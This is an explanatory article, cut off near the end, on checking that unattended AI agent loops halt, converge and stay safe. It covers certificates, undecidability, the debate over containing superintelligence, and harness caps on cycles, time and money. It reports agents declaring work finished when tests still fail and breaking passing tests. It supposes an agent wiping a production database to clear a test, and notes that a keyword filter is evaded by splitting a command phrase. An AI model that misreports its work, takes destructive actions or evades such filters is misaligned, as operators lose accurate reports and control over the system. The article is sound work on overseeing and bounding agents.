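# Verifying that an unattended AI loop will halt, converge or stay safe without a formal proof

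## What there is to verify: halting, convergence and safety

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads a record of the work so far and writes an action, software carries out the action, and the result is added to the record. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or something else stops it. People now leave such loops unattended, with nobody reviewing each cycle, for hours or even weeks. Whoever starts one would like to know beforehand that it will end, settle on an answer and do no damage. Computer scientists and control engineers have long had methods for proving such things about programs and machines. The vocabulary of those methods also applies to agents, although the proofs are usually out of reach.

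Suppose, as a running example, that a software team has a repository with 40 failing tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. In the evening an engineer gives a coding agent the repository and a command line, tells it to make every test pass, and goes home. The agent edits some files, runs the tests and reads the output, then repeats this cycle.

### The loop as a changing state

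Everything that can affect what happens next belongs to the state, s. For the overnight agent that means the files, the message history (all the text the model has read and written) and the outside world: databases, web services, the clock, the money left in the account. In cycle t the model samples an output aₜ, which is to say that it draws the text at random from the continuations it finds probable. The world answers with a response wₜ, such as a test report or an error message. Together they produce the next state:

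sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Ordinary programs can be described in the same way. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by its states, its starting states and a list of pairs (s, s′) in which one iteration can lead from s to s′. A state is reachable if a chain of these steps leads to it from a starting state. The agent differs mainly in that each state has an enormous number of possible successors, because its output is random and the operator does not control the world's response.

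An operator might want to make any of three claims about this process.

- Halting: every run arrives, after finitely many cycles, at a state from which the loop takes no further step.
- Convergence: the run comes as close as one likes to some target state and stays there. This needs a measure of distance between states, and it does not require the loop to stop.
- Safety: no reachable state belongs to a set of unsafe states that the operator has named, for instance those in which the production database has lost customer records.

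None of these properties guarantees success, meaning that the repository ends up correct. Safety alone is especially easy to achieve, because a program that does nothing satisfies every safety requirement, as *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the agent gets 33 of the 40 tests to pass, writes that the work is complete and stops. It has halted without succeeding, which is common. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 real Python projects. Each request started from the code left by the agent's earlier work. The researchers checked every submission with hidden tests and did not show the agent the results. Agents that completed 95% of requests taken individually completed an average of 51% of the chains.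 They submitted work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. Models asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time, so an agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that the work is correct.

A loop can also converge on the wrong answer. The overnight agent might misread a date format, write a faulty fix, and then write nearly the same fix again. The files have stopped changing, but three tests still fail. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studied a milder case, in which one model drafted answers to questions and another criticised them for six rounds. On average, the drafts changed less from round to round, but picking the best-scoring round for each question instead of the last raised the quality score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain is probably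 an artefact, because the same noisy AI judge both picked the best round and scored it. Still, the result suggests that the loop often wrote a better answer than its final one.

Finally, a run can succeed after passing through an unsafe state. For example, an agent might wipe a shared database at two in the morning to clear a stuck test, restore it from a backup at three, and pass all 40 tests by five. The final repository would show no problem, but the claim that the run stayed safe would be false. Cuadron and Gupta found a milder version of this problem. They counted chains whose final code passed every test, then counted again under a stricter rule that every request had to pass at its own step and no passing test could ever break. The stricter count was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for every model. A broken test is much less serious than a lost database, but inspecting only the final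 state would miss both.

### What a finite log can settle

In the morning the engineer has a log, and the log is finite. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work out what such a record can establish about a process that might go on for ever. Their rule has three verdicts. A claim is true, given the log so far, if every possible infinite continuation of the log satisfies it. It is false if no continuation does. Otherwise the log leaves it open. (A halted run fits this scheme if one treats it as sitting in its last state for ever.)

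One log entry showing an unsafe state is enough to refute a safety claim, provided the log records the part of the world where the damage occurred. No log of a loop that is still running can confirm a safety claim, because the next cycle might do the damage. A log confirms the claim "it will halt eventually" once the loop halts, but can never refute it, because after 10,000 cycles the agent might still stop at cycle 10,001. Computer scientists call claims that no finite record can refute liveness claims. Amjad and colleagues credit the informal distinction between safety and liveness to Lamport, and its precise form to Alpern and Schneider.

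Convergence is the hardest of the three properties to verify. For example, a finite log can neither confirm nor refute the claim that the files never change again from some cycle onwards. The loop could edit a file after a long period without changes, or stop making changes permanently after a long period of edits.

| Claim about a loop that is still running | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? |
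|---|---|---|
| It never enters an unsafe state | No | Yes, with one unsafe entry |
| It will halt eventually | Yes, once it halts | No |
| It will settle and stay settled | No | No |
| It halts within N cycles | Yes, if it halts in time | Yes, at cycle N |

The second row has one exception. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) mentions a repeated state as the simplest witness that a program will not halt. If the next state depends only on the present one, a process that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever. This argument does not apply to the coding agent, because its outputs are random and because its message history keeps growing, so the full state does not recur even when the files do. Seeing the same files again suggests a problem but does not prove that the agent will never halt.

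The practical remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to add a deadline. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* counts a result "within two seconds" as a safety property, since two seconds without a result is a bad event that has visibly happened. The engineer can likewise replace "the agent will halt" with "the agent will halt within 500 cycles" and check the log at cycle 500. The new claim is stronger, because an agent that would have finished at cycle 510 violates it. A hard cap, which is a limit that the model cannot waive, makes the new claim true by stopping the agent at the deadline, whatever state the repository is in at the time.

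### Ranking functions

A log covers one run. Verifying a property of every run in advance requires a certificate, which consists of a function that assigns a number to each state and inequalities that someone has checked over all the states the process can reach. Halting, convergence and safety each need a different kind of certificate.

For halting it is a ranking function, f. Whenever the loop can step from s to s′, two things must hold, for some fixed amount δ greater than zero:

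- f(s) ≥ 0
- f(s) − f(s′) ≥ δ

The loop can then take at most f(s₀)/δ + 1 steps from its starting state s₀. For example, a loop that starts at x = 7 and subtracts 2 as long as x is positive produces the values 7, 5, 3, 1, −1. With f(x) = x and δ = 2, the bound is 4.5, so the loop can take at most four steps, and it takes exactly four. The amount δ must be fixed because a sequence like 1, ½, ¼, … decreases forever without reaching zero.

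Li and colleagues give a less obvious case. While x is positive, the program replaces x by x − y and then adds 1 to y. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, the values of x are 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2, −2. The loop always halts, but they show that no formula of the form ax + by + c ranks it. The pair of functions −y and x does rank it, because −y falls by one on each pass until y is positive, and x then falls until the loop ends. Someone watching only x would see it rise at first, even though the loop is certain to halt. Their system, in which a language model proposes ranking functions and a separate verifier checks them, found valid ones for 333 of 358 terminating C programs.

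In the overnight example, the obvious candidate for a ranking function is the number of failing tests, which starts at 40 and cannot go below zero. The count must also fall by at least one in every cycle, and the natural way to guarantee that is for every cycle to fix at least one test and break none. A cycle that fixes three tests and breaks one also lowers the count, but an agent that sometimes breaks tests may not always fix more than it breaks. If the count did fall every cycle, the work would finish in at most 40 cycles.

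Benchmark builders apply much the same condition to the human changes they use as reference solutions. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept a developer's change only if the tests for the new behaviour fail before it and pass after it, and the tests that already passed still pass.

Language-model agents violate both halves of the condition, most visibly "breaks none". In 23 to 43% of Cuadron and Gupta's attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request. For "fixes at least one", when the researchers told agents that their work had failed verification and gave them one round to repair it, more than half of the mistakes remained. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points. Pan and colleagues tested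 five coding systems with two models each and found that two-thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from their own earlier work already failed earlier tests. Only 1.9% of the tasks built on those repositories ended with every accumulated test passing.

The overnight agent would probably have less trouble than these figures suggest, because it can run all of its tests, while the agents in both studies could not see the tests used to grade them. The engineer could also have software undo any cycle that breaks a test, which would enforce "breaks none" and keep the count from ever rising. Nothing comparable enforces "fixes at least one", so the count could still stay at seven until morning.

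### Lyapunov functions

Convergence has its own certificate, the Lyapunov function, V. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, state the conditions for a process that moves from x to F(x) and has its target at 0. V must be continuous and satisfy:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0

A process that multiplies x by −½ at each step converges without halting. Starting from 8, x goes to −4, 2, −1 and so on, getting closer to 0 but never reaching it. V(x) = x² takes the values 64, 16, 4, 1 and so on. It falls at every step, but by less each time, so it cannot also serve as a ranking function.

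Nobody has such a function for a coding agent. The classical theorems require conditions such as a limit on how far one step can stretch the distance between two states, and Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, observes that nobody can verify these conditions for a prompt that transforms text. Shrivastava first claimed that the drafting loop was certain to approach a single fixed answer, then withdrew the claim. The distance between successive drafts shrank on average, but it shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs. That distance also can't serve as V, which has to measure how far away the target is. Successive drafts can keep getting closer together without approaching a target, since steps of length 1, ½, ⅓ and so on eventually add up to more than any given distance.

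### Barrier certificates

For safety one looks for a function B whose zero level no step can cross. In the form that Cao and colleagues use:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(F(x)) ≥ 0

Imagine a job that in each cycle deletes half of its temporary files and then writes 2 GB of new ones. It starts with at most 5 GB, and the server crashes above 6 GB. Let x be the space in use, so that F(x) = x/2 + 2, and let B(x) = 5 − x. Every starting state has B ≥ 0 and every crash has B < 0. From any x up to 5 the next value is at most 4.5, so B stays positive and the job can never fill the disk. (Some authors flip the sign: in the survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the safe side is the one where B is negative.)

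For the overnight agent, the third inequality has to hold for every output the model could sample, including a command to delete the database. A proof would therefore have to rest almost entirely on what the agent's credentials allow rather than on what the model tends to write. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) states that the existence of a barrier certificate is a sufficient condition for safety, so a system may be safe even if no certificate has been found for it.

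### Certificate and measurement

The inequalities are also easy to test, but passing a test does not prove them. Cao and colleagues have a language model propose certificates and first test each one on a sample of states. In one example with two variables, the starting states lie within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and the model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². They found no violation in the sample but did not accept the proposal, because passing on sampled states "provides no guarantee" about the others. Automatic solvers then proved three of the four conditions and timed out on the last. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, accepted a proof of the last condition on the third attempt. Manganaris and colleagues warn that a certificate trained as a neural network can likewise satisfy the conditions on its training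 data and violate them elsewhere.

No general procedure can find a certificate for every loop that does halt, converge or stay safe. Even the weaker kind of certificate used for random processes, where the quantity need only fall on average, requires a proof over all reachable states. Engineers will normally have measurements instead, which cover only the states the process has visited. If a log shows 40 failing tests, then 36, 31, 27 and 24, the count has fallen in each of the four cycles, as a ranking function would. But the agent may still reach a state where the only fix it can find for test 23 breaks test 8, and the only fix it can find for test 8 breaks test 23.

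## Why a proof is usually unavailable

A proof needs a mathematical description of everything the loop might do next, and nobody can write one for a language model working on a live server. This is a larger obstacle than the one people often cite to explain why nobody can verify an AI agent. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no tool can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, but his result doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

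### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program and any input for it, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". This assumption leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. Write a program D that takes the text of a program P and asks H whether P halts when P's input is its own text.
2. If H answers "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
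3. Run D on its own text. If H answers that D halts, D runs forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D halts.

H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time.

Safety questions are undecidable too. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether that program ever deletes the customer database. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database exactly if T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same argument applies to convergence if we replace the deletion with a loop that rewrites a file forever, because the file then stays settled exactly if T never halts.

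Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

### What the theorems leave open

These arguments rule out any method that has to work for every program, but a proof about one program may still be easy. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. It compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

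A loop with a step counter is almost as easy. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the cycle around the model, can start a counter at 500, subtract one before each cycle and stop at zero. The counter is then a ranking function with δ = 1, so the loop halts whatever the model writes, as long as each cycle finishes.

A verification tool may also return "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. Practical tools give up completeness. They accept only the programs they can prove correct, so they reject some correct ones.

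Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so a program without randomness or outside input must either halt or repeat a state within that many steps. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle, but running that many steps is usually impractical. For a million bits, which is less than a photograph takes up, the number of states has about 300,000 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest designing systems with closer to 2⁸⁰ states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would still need 38 million years to check them all.

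### The dispute over containing AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting argument to machines far more intelligent than people. It divides containment into two tasks: predicting whether a program will harm humans when it runs on a given input, and blocking the run if it will. The prediction task is undecidable by the argument above, with "harm humans" in place of "delete the database".

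They extend this result from programs in general to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine. They also point out that intuition is unreliable even for tiny programs. One Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, and one with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴.

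Critics objected to extending the proof from programs in general to AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is pessimistic about confining AI, but notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any computer, yet nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in that way.

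The overnight agent is not a superintelligence, but it nearly meets the theorem's assumption because it can write any program and run it on the server. It needs that ability to run the tests. However, the theorem uses a strict definition of containment, in which the control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. It does not rule out a control that also blocks some harmless runs. If the agent cannot reach the production database, the data is safe whatever program the agent runs, and nobody has to predict what the program will do. This restriction also prevents the agent from doing harmless things with the database.

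Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it, that we should build only systems that halt by design. One pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. In principle, one could run the network on every possible input and have a "judge" function approve or reject each output. But this would take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ runs for inputs of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, a number with 2,409 digits. They therefore prefer a filter, which applies the judge to each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a standard reply that the judge accepts.

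They then show why the guarantee does not extend to agents, because a model that halts on every call can still be called in an endless loop, and the judge has approved only single outputs. Their main remedy is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility of R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This makes stopping the best choice, but it is weaker than a counter because it guarantees a stop only if the system reliably makes the best choice, and nobody has shown that a language model does.

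Melo and colleagues concede that a system that always halts may still be misaligned or impossible to check in practice. An engineer can therefore take little from the dispute beyond the counter. To prove anything more about this loop, someone would have to find a certificate for it.

### Learning a certificate, then checking it

Finding a certificate is usually much harder than checking one. The program described earlier, which replaces x by x − y and then adds 1 to y, has no ranking function of the form ax + by + c. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give a quadratic one for nearly the same program with the sign of y reversed. Adapted to this program, it becomes (y − 1)² + 2x. Few people would guess this formula, but a line of algebra shows that it falls by one on every pass. When x starts at 5 and y at −2, its values are 19, 18, 17,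 16, 15, 14, 13, 12.

Learn-then-check methods use machine learning to guess and a solver to check the guess. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a formula and can often prove that there are none. *Neural Termination Analysis* (Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, 2021) applies this approach to Java programs. One of its examples is a loop that adds 1 to x while x is less than y or less than z. The method works as follows, with a later refinement included in step 4.

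1. Collect traces. Run the program from random starting values and record the variables on every pass. One run starts at x = 5, y = −3, z = 10 and stops when x reaches 10.
2. Fit a candidate. Train a small neural network f, built so that its output cannot go below zero, to minimise the average of max{f(s′) − f(s) + δ, 0} over all recorded steps from s to s′. The average is zero exactly if f falls by at least δ at every recorded step.
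3. Look for a counterexample. Translate the program and the network into formulas, and ask the solver for any state from which the loop takes a step while f falls by less than δ.
4. If the solver finds such a state, add it to the data and train again. If it proves that none exists, f is a ranking function.

Suppose the only trace were the run in step 1. Training might then produce max{z − x, 0}, which falls from 5 to 0 along that trace. The solver could return the counterexample x = 0, y = 1, z = 0, where the loop takes a step because x is less than y, but the candidate stays at 0. After more training, the network could learn max{y − x, 0} + max{z − x, 0}, the function the 2021 system learned. That system's solver proved that this function falls by at least one on every pass, for all values of the variables.

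That system found ranking functions for over 75% of the problems in a standard collection. Most needed fewer than ten artificial neurons and at most a thousand sample runs. When a check failed, the system returned an inconclusive result. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) added the retraining step and moved from software to circuit designs.

Besides halting, they also verify requirements about the order of events. They attach a monitor that raises a flag infinitely often during any run that breaks the requirement. Then they train a function that falls at every flag and never rises in between. Since the function cannot fall forever, every run raises only finitely many flags, so no run can break the requirement. On 194 hardware problems, for any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool.

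The first two steps require only logs, which the overnight agent produces in abundance. An engineer could use them to train a network whose output falls along every run the team has recorded. The third step, which turns that network into a proof, requires the program.

### How far current methods reach

For barrier certificates, checking is often the slow part. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that avoids exact calculation. It divides the state space into small regions and encloses the neural network, its slope and the system's motion between linear upper and lower bounds. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether a region passes, the method splits the region and checks the smaller ones. One certificate took 1.66 seconds to check this way, compared with 635 seconds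 using a solver. Another, with a network of the same modest size, required more than three million regions and 36 minutes.

Dividing the state space into boxes becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because splitting each of n variables into just two ranges gives 2ⁿ boxes. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any quantity now never lowers any quantity later. If higher values are also never safer, the highest corner of a box gives the worst outcome, and checking the corners covers all the states in between. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, using 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes of computing. Earlier methods they tried on a different system did not finish within 12 hours, even with only three variables.

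Language models have made the guessing more flexible. Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 systems by having a model propose certificates, which were then checked by solvers and the proof assistant Lean. For 63 of the systems, a single proposal without feedback was enough. Using both kinds of checker helped, since solvers alone verified 57 systems and Lean alone verified 60. Detailed error messages also helped the model repair failed Lean proofs. It repaired 1 of 26 when told only that the proof had failed, and 21 when given an organised account of what had gone wrong.

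Medley and Manolios divided the work of proving halting in a similar way. They asked two language models to propose ranking functions and used the theorem prover ACL2s to check them. To rule out memorised answers, they built new problems, for instance by joining two known functions with a switch that selects which one runs. Adding the ranking functions of the two parts gives one that works for the combination, but the stronger model often failed on it even after succeeding on both parts.

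The prover's built-in analysis is good at splitting a function into its loops, so the researchers used it for that and had the stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, propose a ranking function for each loop. This combination solved 39% more problems than the best language model alone, and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone. On some hard problems, the model got stuck in a loop. It tried a formula containing the constant 3121, then 3122, then 3123, and stopped only when it had filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

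| Method | What the user must supply | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Neural termination analysis (Giacobbe and colleagues, 2021) | The program's code | A solver |
| Neural model checking (Giacobbe and colleagues, 2024) | The circuit design and the requirement | A solver |
| Bound propagation (Vertovec and colleagues) | The equations of motion, or a limit on how fast they vary | Linear bounds on each region |
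| Monotonicity (Alavi and colleagues) | A simulator that can start from any state, and a system known to be monotone | Queries at the corners of boxes |
| Certificates written by a language model (Cao and colleagues) | The equations of motion, the starting states and the unsafe states | Solvers and Lean |
| Ranking functions written by a language model (Medley and Manolios) | The function's definition | The ACL2s prover |

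Five of the six methods need a written description of how the system's state changes. The monotonicity method doesn't, but it needs a simulator that the user can set to any state, and someone must know in advance that the system has a particular structural property.

### What a language-model loop lacks

To use any of these methods on the overnight agent, the engineer would have to write the rule sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ) as a formula. If the model's weights are public, the model's part of that formula exists but is enormous. The largest barrier network that Vertovec and colleagues certified has fewer than 70,000 weights, while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. No formula exists for the world's part, which includes when the test server times out, what the package registry will deliver tomorrow, and what a colleague will commit at midnight. A simulator like the one used by Alavi and colleagues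 would have to reproduce all of this from any starting point. The system would also have to be monotone, and a repair that breaks another test shows that it isn't.

The state also consists mostly of text, while the certificates above take numbers. The 2021 termination method extracts numerical variables from the program's memory, and for the agent the natural choice is the number of failing tests. But two repositories with seven failing tests each can develop differently, and a single bad edit can raise the count from 7 to 40. The count alone can't rule out such a jump, so a solver would find a counterexample immediately. A longer list of numbers would help only if it captured what determines the agent's next steps.

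Random sampling makes a proof harder, because a certificate has to cover even text the model is very unlikely to write. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero does not fully solve the problem, since Medley and Manolios report that their models' output still varied unless they also fixed the random seed. A certificate about only the average change would need reliable bounds on the model's probabilities for every message history it might receive.

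A proof also applies only to a particular F, and F can change after the proof is finished. Medley and Manolios ran their models on their own hardware partly because public services do not guarantee that a model stays the same during an experiment. If a provider replaces the model, a compiler is updated or a web service changes, the earlier proof no longer describes the loop that is running. Such changes are likely in a loop that runs for weeks, and the agent itself may install some of them.

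Without a formula, the engineer is back to testing a candidate on sampled states. If the inequality fails in one state out of a million, a random sample of 1,000 states will miss every failure 99.9% of the time. The agent also doesn't visit states at random, so an unusual bug may lead it into the kind of state that the sample left out and keep it there all night.

### The case for proof

Some researchers want to remove these obstacles by changing how people build AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers provide a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the AI meets the specification within that world model. Melo and colleagues cite Tegmark and Omohundro, who go further, arguing that provably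 safe systems are the only viable path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

Their case has force because a proof covers states that no test has reached, including those an attacker would look for. A small, simple program can also check a proof without anyone having to trust its author, so even an untrustworthy AI can search for one. The search now takes little computing time. Cao and colleagues needed two and a half hours of running time for all 105 of their systems.

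Even when proofs are easy to produce, they do not supply a world model. A theorem about a model of the server applies to the real server only as far as the model is accurate, and an omission from the model does not show up as a gap in the proof. The specification is also a problem. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty of their filter. Even with exact equations and an exact specification, Cao and colleagues' system failed to solve 24 of its 105 problems.

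The strength of these objections depends on the system. Engineers have good equations for many machines and power networks, so the programme looks promising there. For a coding agent with internet access, the sceptics seem to be right for now, because nobody has a world model that includes the package registry and a colleague working at midnight. Trying to write one would be a poor use of an engineer's time.

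### The parts that can be proved

The harness is easier to prove things about because it is ordinary code and usually short. Suppose it allows 500 cycles, each with one model call limited to 5 minutes and one command limited to 10 minutes. The loop then ends within 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours. This proof treats the model's output as arbitrary text, so it still holds if the model changes. It assumes that the timers work and that the agent cannot alter the harness.

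Some properties of a harness are simple enough to check by brute force. If its relevant state is the counter and three yes-or-no permissions, it has 501 × 8 = 4,008 states, and a program can check each one to confirm that none lets the agent run a command without the right permission. The layer underneath can also be formally verified, since CSER notes that researchers have done this for the implementation of an operating system.

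For a filter, one can prove that no command reaches the server unless the judge has approved it, but how useful that proof is depends on what the judge checks for. A judge that rejects any command containing the words "drop database" will approve a script that assembles the phrase from two halves. A judge that had to determine what every script would eventually do would face the undecidable problem that Alfonseca and colleagues describe. Limits on which files, accounts and addresses the server makes available avoid this problem, because they hold regardless of what the script does.

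The code that the agent writes can also come with proofs. Medley and Manolios point out that Lean, Rocq and ACL2 accept a logical function only after a proof that it terminates, and a team could require such a proof for every function in a critical part of the repository. A date parser that passed would halt on every input, but the agent might still use up all 500 cycles without writing one that the prover accepts.

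## Limiting the run and checking that the limit holds

The step counter described earlier gives the only halting guarantee that is always available to an operator. The cap allows at most N cycles, so if no cycle takes longer than τ seconds, the loop ends within Nτ seconds.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove this for a controller that alternates between a worker and an independent check. They also tested the controller on data with 1 to 16 faulty records. A script repaired one record per attempt, and the controller allowed at most ten attempts. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine cases. With 12 or 16 faulty records, the controller stopped after the tenth attempt and left the remaining records unrepaired.

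### How a counter fails

The guarantee holds only if every route to another cycle advances the counter, nothing resets the counter, and each cycle ends. Real harnesses have broken each of these conditions.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists problems found while building one desktop harness and testing ten others. In one, a branch of the code continues the run without increasing the step count, so the run never reaches its limit. A retry after a dropped connection could easily do this. The safest place for the counter is therefore the single function that sends requests to the model.

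Resets are harder to spot. Suppose one agent writes code and another writes tests, and each may send work back to the other twice. If sending work back also restores the other agent's allowance, the two can continue forever with credit always left on both counters. Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with one repair counter for the whole run, which nothing resets. If step v may make mᵥ attempts per round and the run allows R rounds of repair, then

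total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

Three steps with caps of 10, 10 and 5 and two repair rounds can make at most 75 attempts. The proof uses two numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left in the current round, much like −y and x earlier. Each attempt reduces the number of attempts left. A repair raises that number again but uses up one of the R repair rounds.

A crash can also reset a counter that the harness keeps only in memory. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the code that reads the repair count from the saved log, their test of that code never finished.

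Timeouts often fail because the harness stops waiting for a command without killing it. In one of Joshi's tests, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its 3-second limit, but the command kept running until it finished, holding up the run for 45 seconds. Killing the command and every process it has started fixes this.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a worse case in their own system. All 69 of their loop descriptions declared a time limit, but the controller checked it only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. They suggest asking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. For their own time limit, they now have a test with a 2-second limit, which takes 60.1 seconds when they remove the enforcement code.

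The engineer can do the same for the overnight agent in a few minutes by replacing the model with a script that never declares the task finished, setting the cap to five cycles, and including a command that sleeps for an hour. The engineer then kills the harness halfway through and restarts it. The run should still end after five cycles in total, with no processes left running.

### What each kind of limit misses

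A cap on cycles is a poor guide to the bill because the model rereads its message history on every call. If each cycle adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), the model reads about 5 million tokens in total over 100 cycles and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the cap roughly quadruples the reading.

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
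| Cycles | How often the harness asks the model to act | A single cycle that is very long or expensive |
| Elapsed time | When the run ends | Parallel calls that spend a lot before the deadline |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Slow commands, and paid services that the agent calls |
| Money | The bill | Charges that the harness learns of late or cannot price |
| Irreversible actions | The number of emails, payments or deletions | The damage that a single one can do |

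Operators usually combine several of these limits, and the run ends when it reaches any one of them. In a typical set, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) allowed each trial 2 million tokens and two hours. Its simplest agent was also limited to 200 iterations and to 120 seconds for each Python execution.

Money is the hardest of these to cap, because the exact charge is known only after the call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, drawn from public reports on 21 software projects. These incidents show that the problem recurs, but they don't measure how common it is. A reliable cap reserves a cautious estimate of the charge before each call, refuses the call if the estimate exceeds what is left, and corrects the balance afterwards. A four-line Python counter that worked this way never overspent in 30 runs with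 a single agent.

The estimate has to be high enough to cover the actual cost, but an estimate that is too high can stop a run with money left. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. The reservation can still be too small, because some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider bills for but that the cap on output length does not cover. For a model with no known price, Joshi recommends refusing to start a run with a money cap, since counting the price as zero would disable the cap.

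A limit on irreversible actions is mainly a safety measure, and a later section discusses it.

### Nested limits multiply

Suppose the overnight agent may take 50 turns, with up to 3 attempts per turn. Each attempt may start 4 sub-agents, which are further agents that handle part of the work, and each sub-agent may make 50 model calls. Every level has a cap, but together they allow

50 × 3 × 4 × 50 = 30,000 calls

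At 2 cents a call that is $600, whereas someone who saw only the limit of 50 turns might expect to pay $1.

Retries further multiply the number of requests. Joshi's harness could send a failing request three times in each of six rounds, or 18 times in all, so if all 30,000 calls kept failing, it would send 540,000 requests. *PAST-Bench* (2026) also nests limits, allowing 25 outer turns and, for one of its agents, up to 50 iterations within each turn. That allows 1,250 iterations before any retries, although a 300-second timeout also applies.

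*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends a ceiling that accounts for this multiplication. It also forbids an inner loop from starting the loop that called it. Without that rule, the number of levels has no limit, so the product has none either.

Giving the whole run one budget, say 2,000 calls, and making every level draw on it is simpler. The inner caps are still useful because they keep one sub-agent from using up the whole budget. But a shared budget can fail when sub-agents run in parallel. If $1 is left and four sub-agents check at the same moment whether they can each afford 40 cents, all four may proceed and spend $1.60. In Khan's test of this, the version without a lock overspent in 30 of 30 runs. The version with a lock never overspent, because only one sub-agent at a time could check the balance and subtract from it.

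### Finding loops that no limit covers

In a large project, it can be hard to tell by reading the code whether a cap covers every loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches for loops that no cap covers. The paper defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or actions that enlarge the stored state, without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is a chain of steps that leads back to its start, for instance from a model's output to a tool, then to the message history, then to the next model call.

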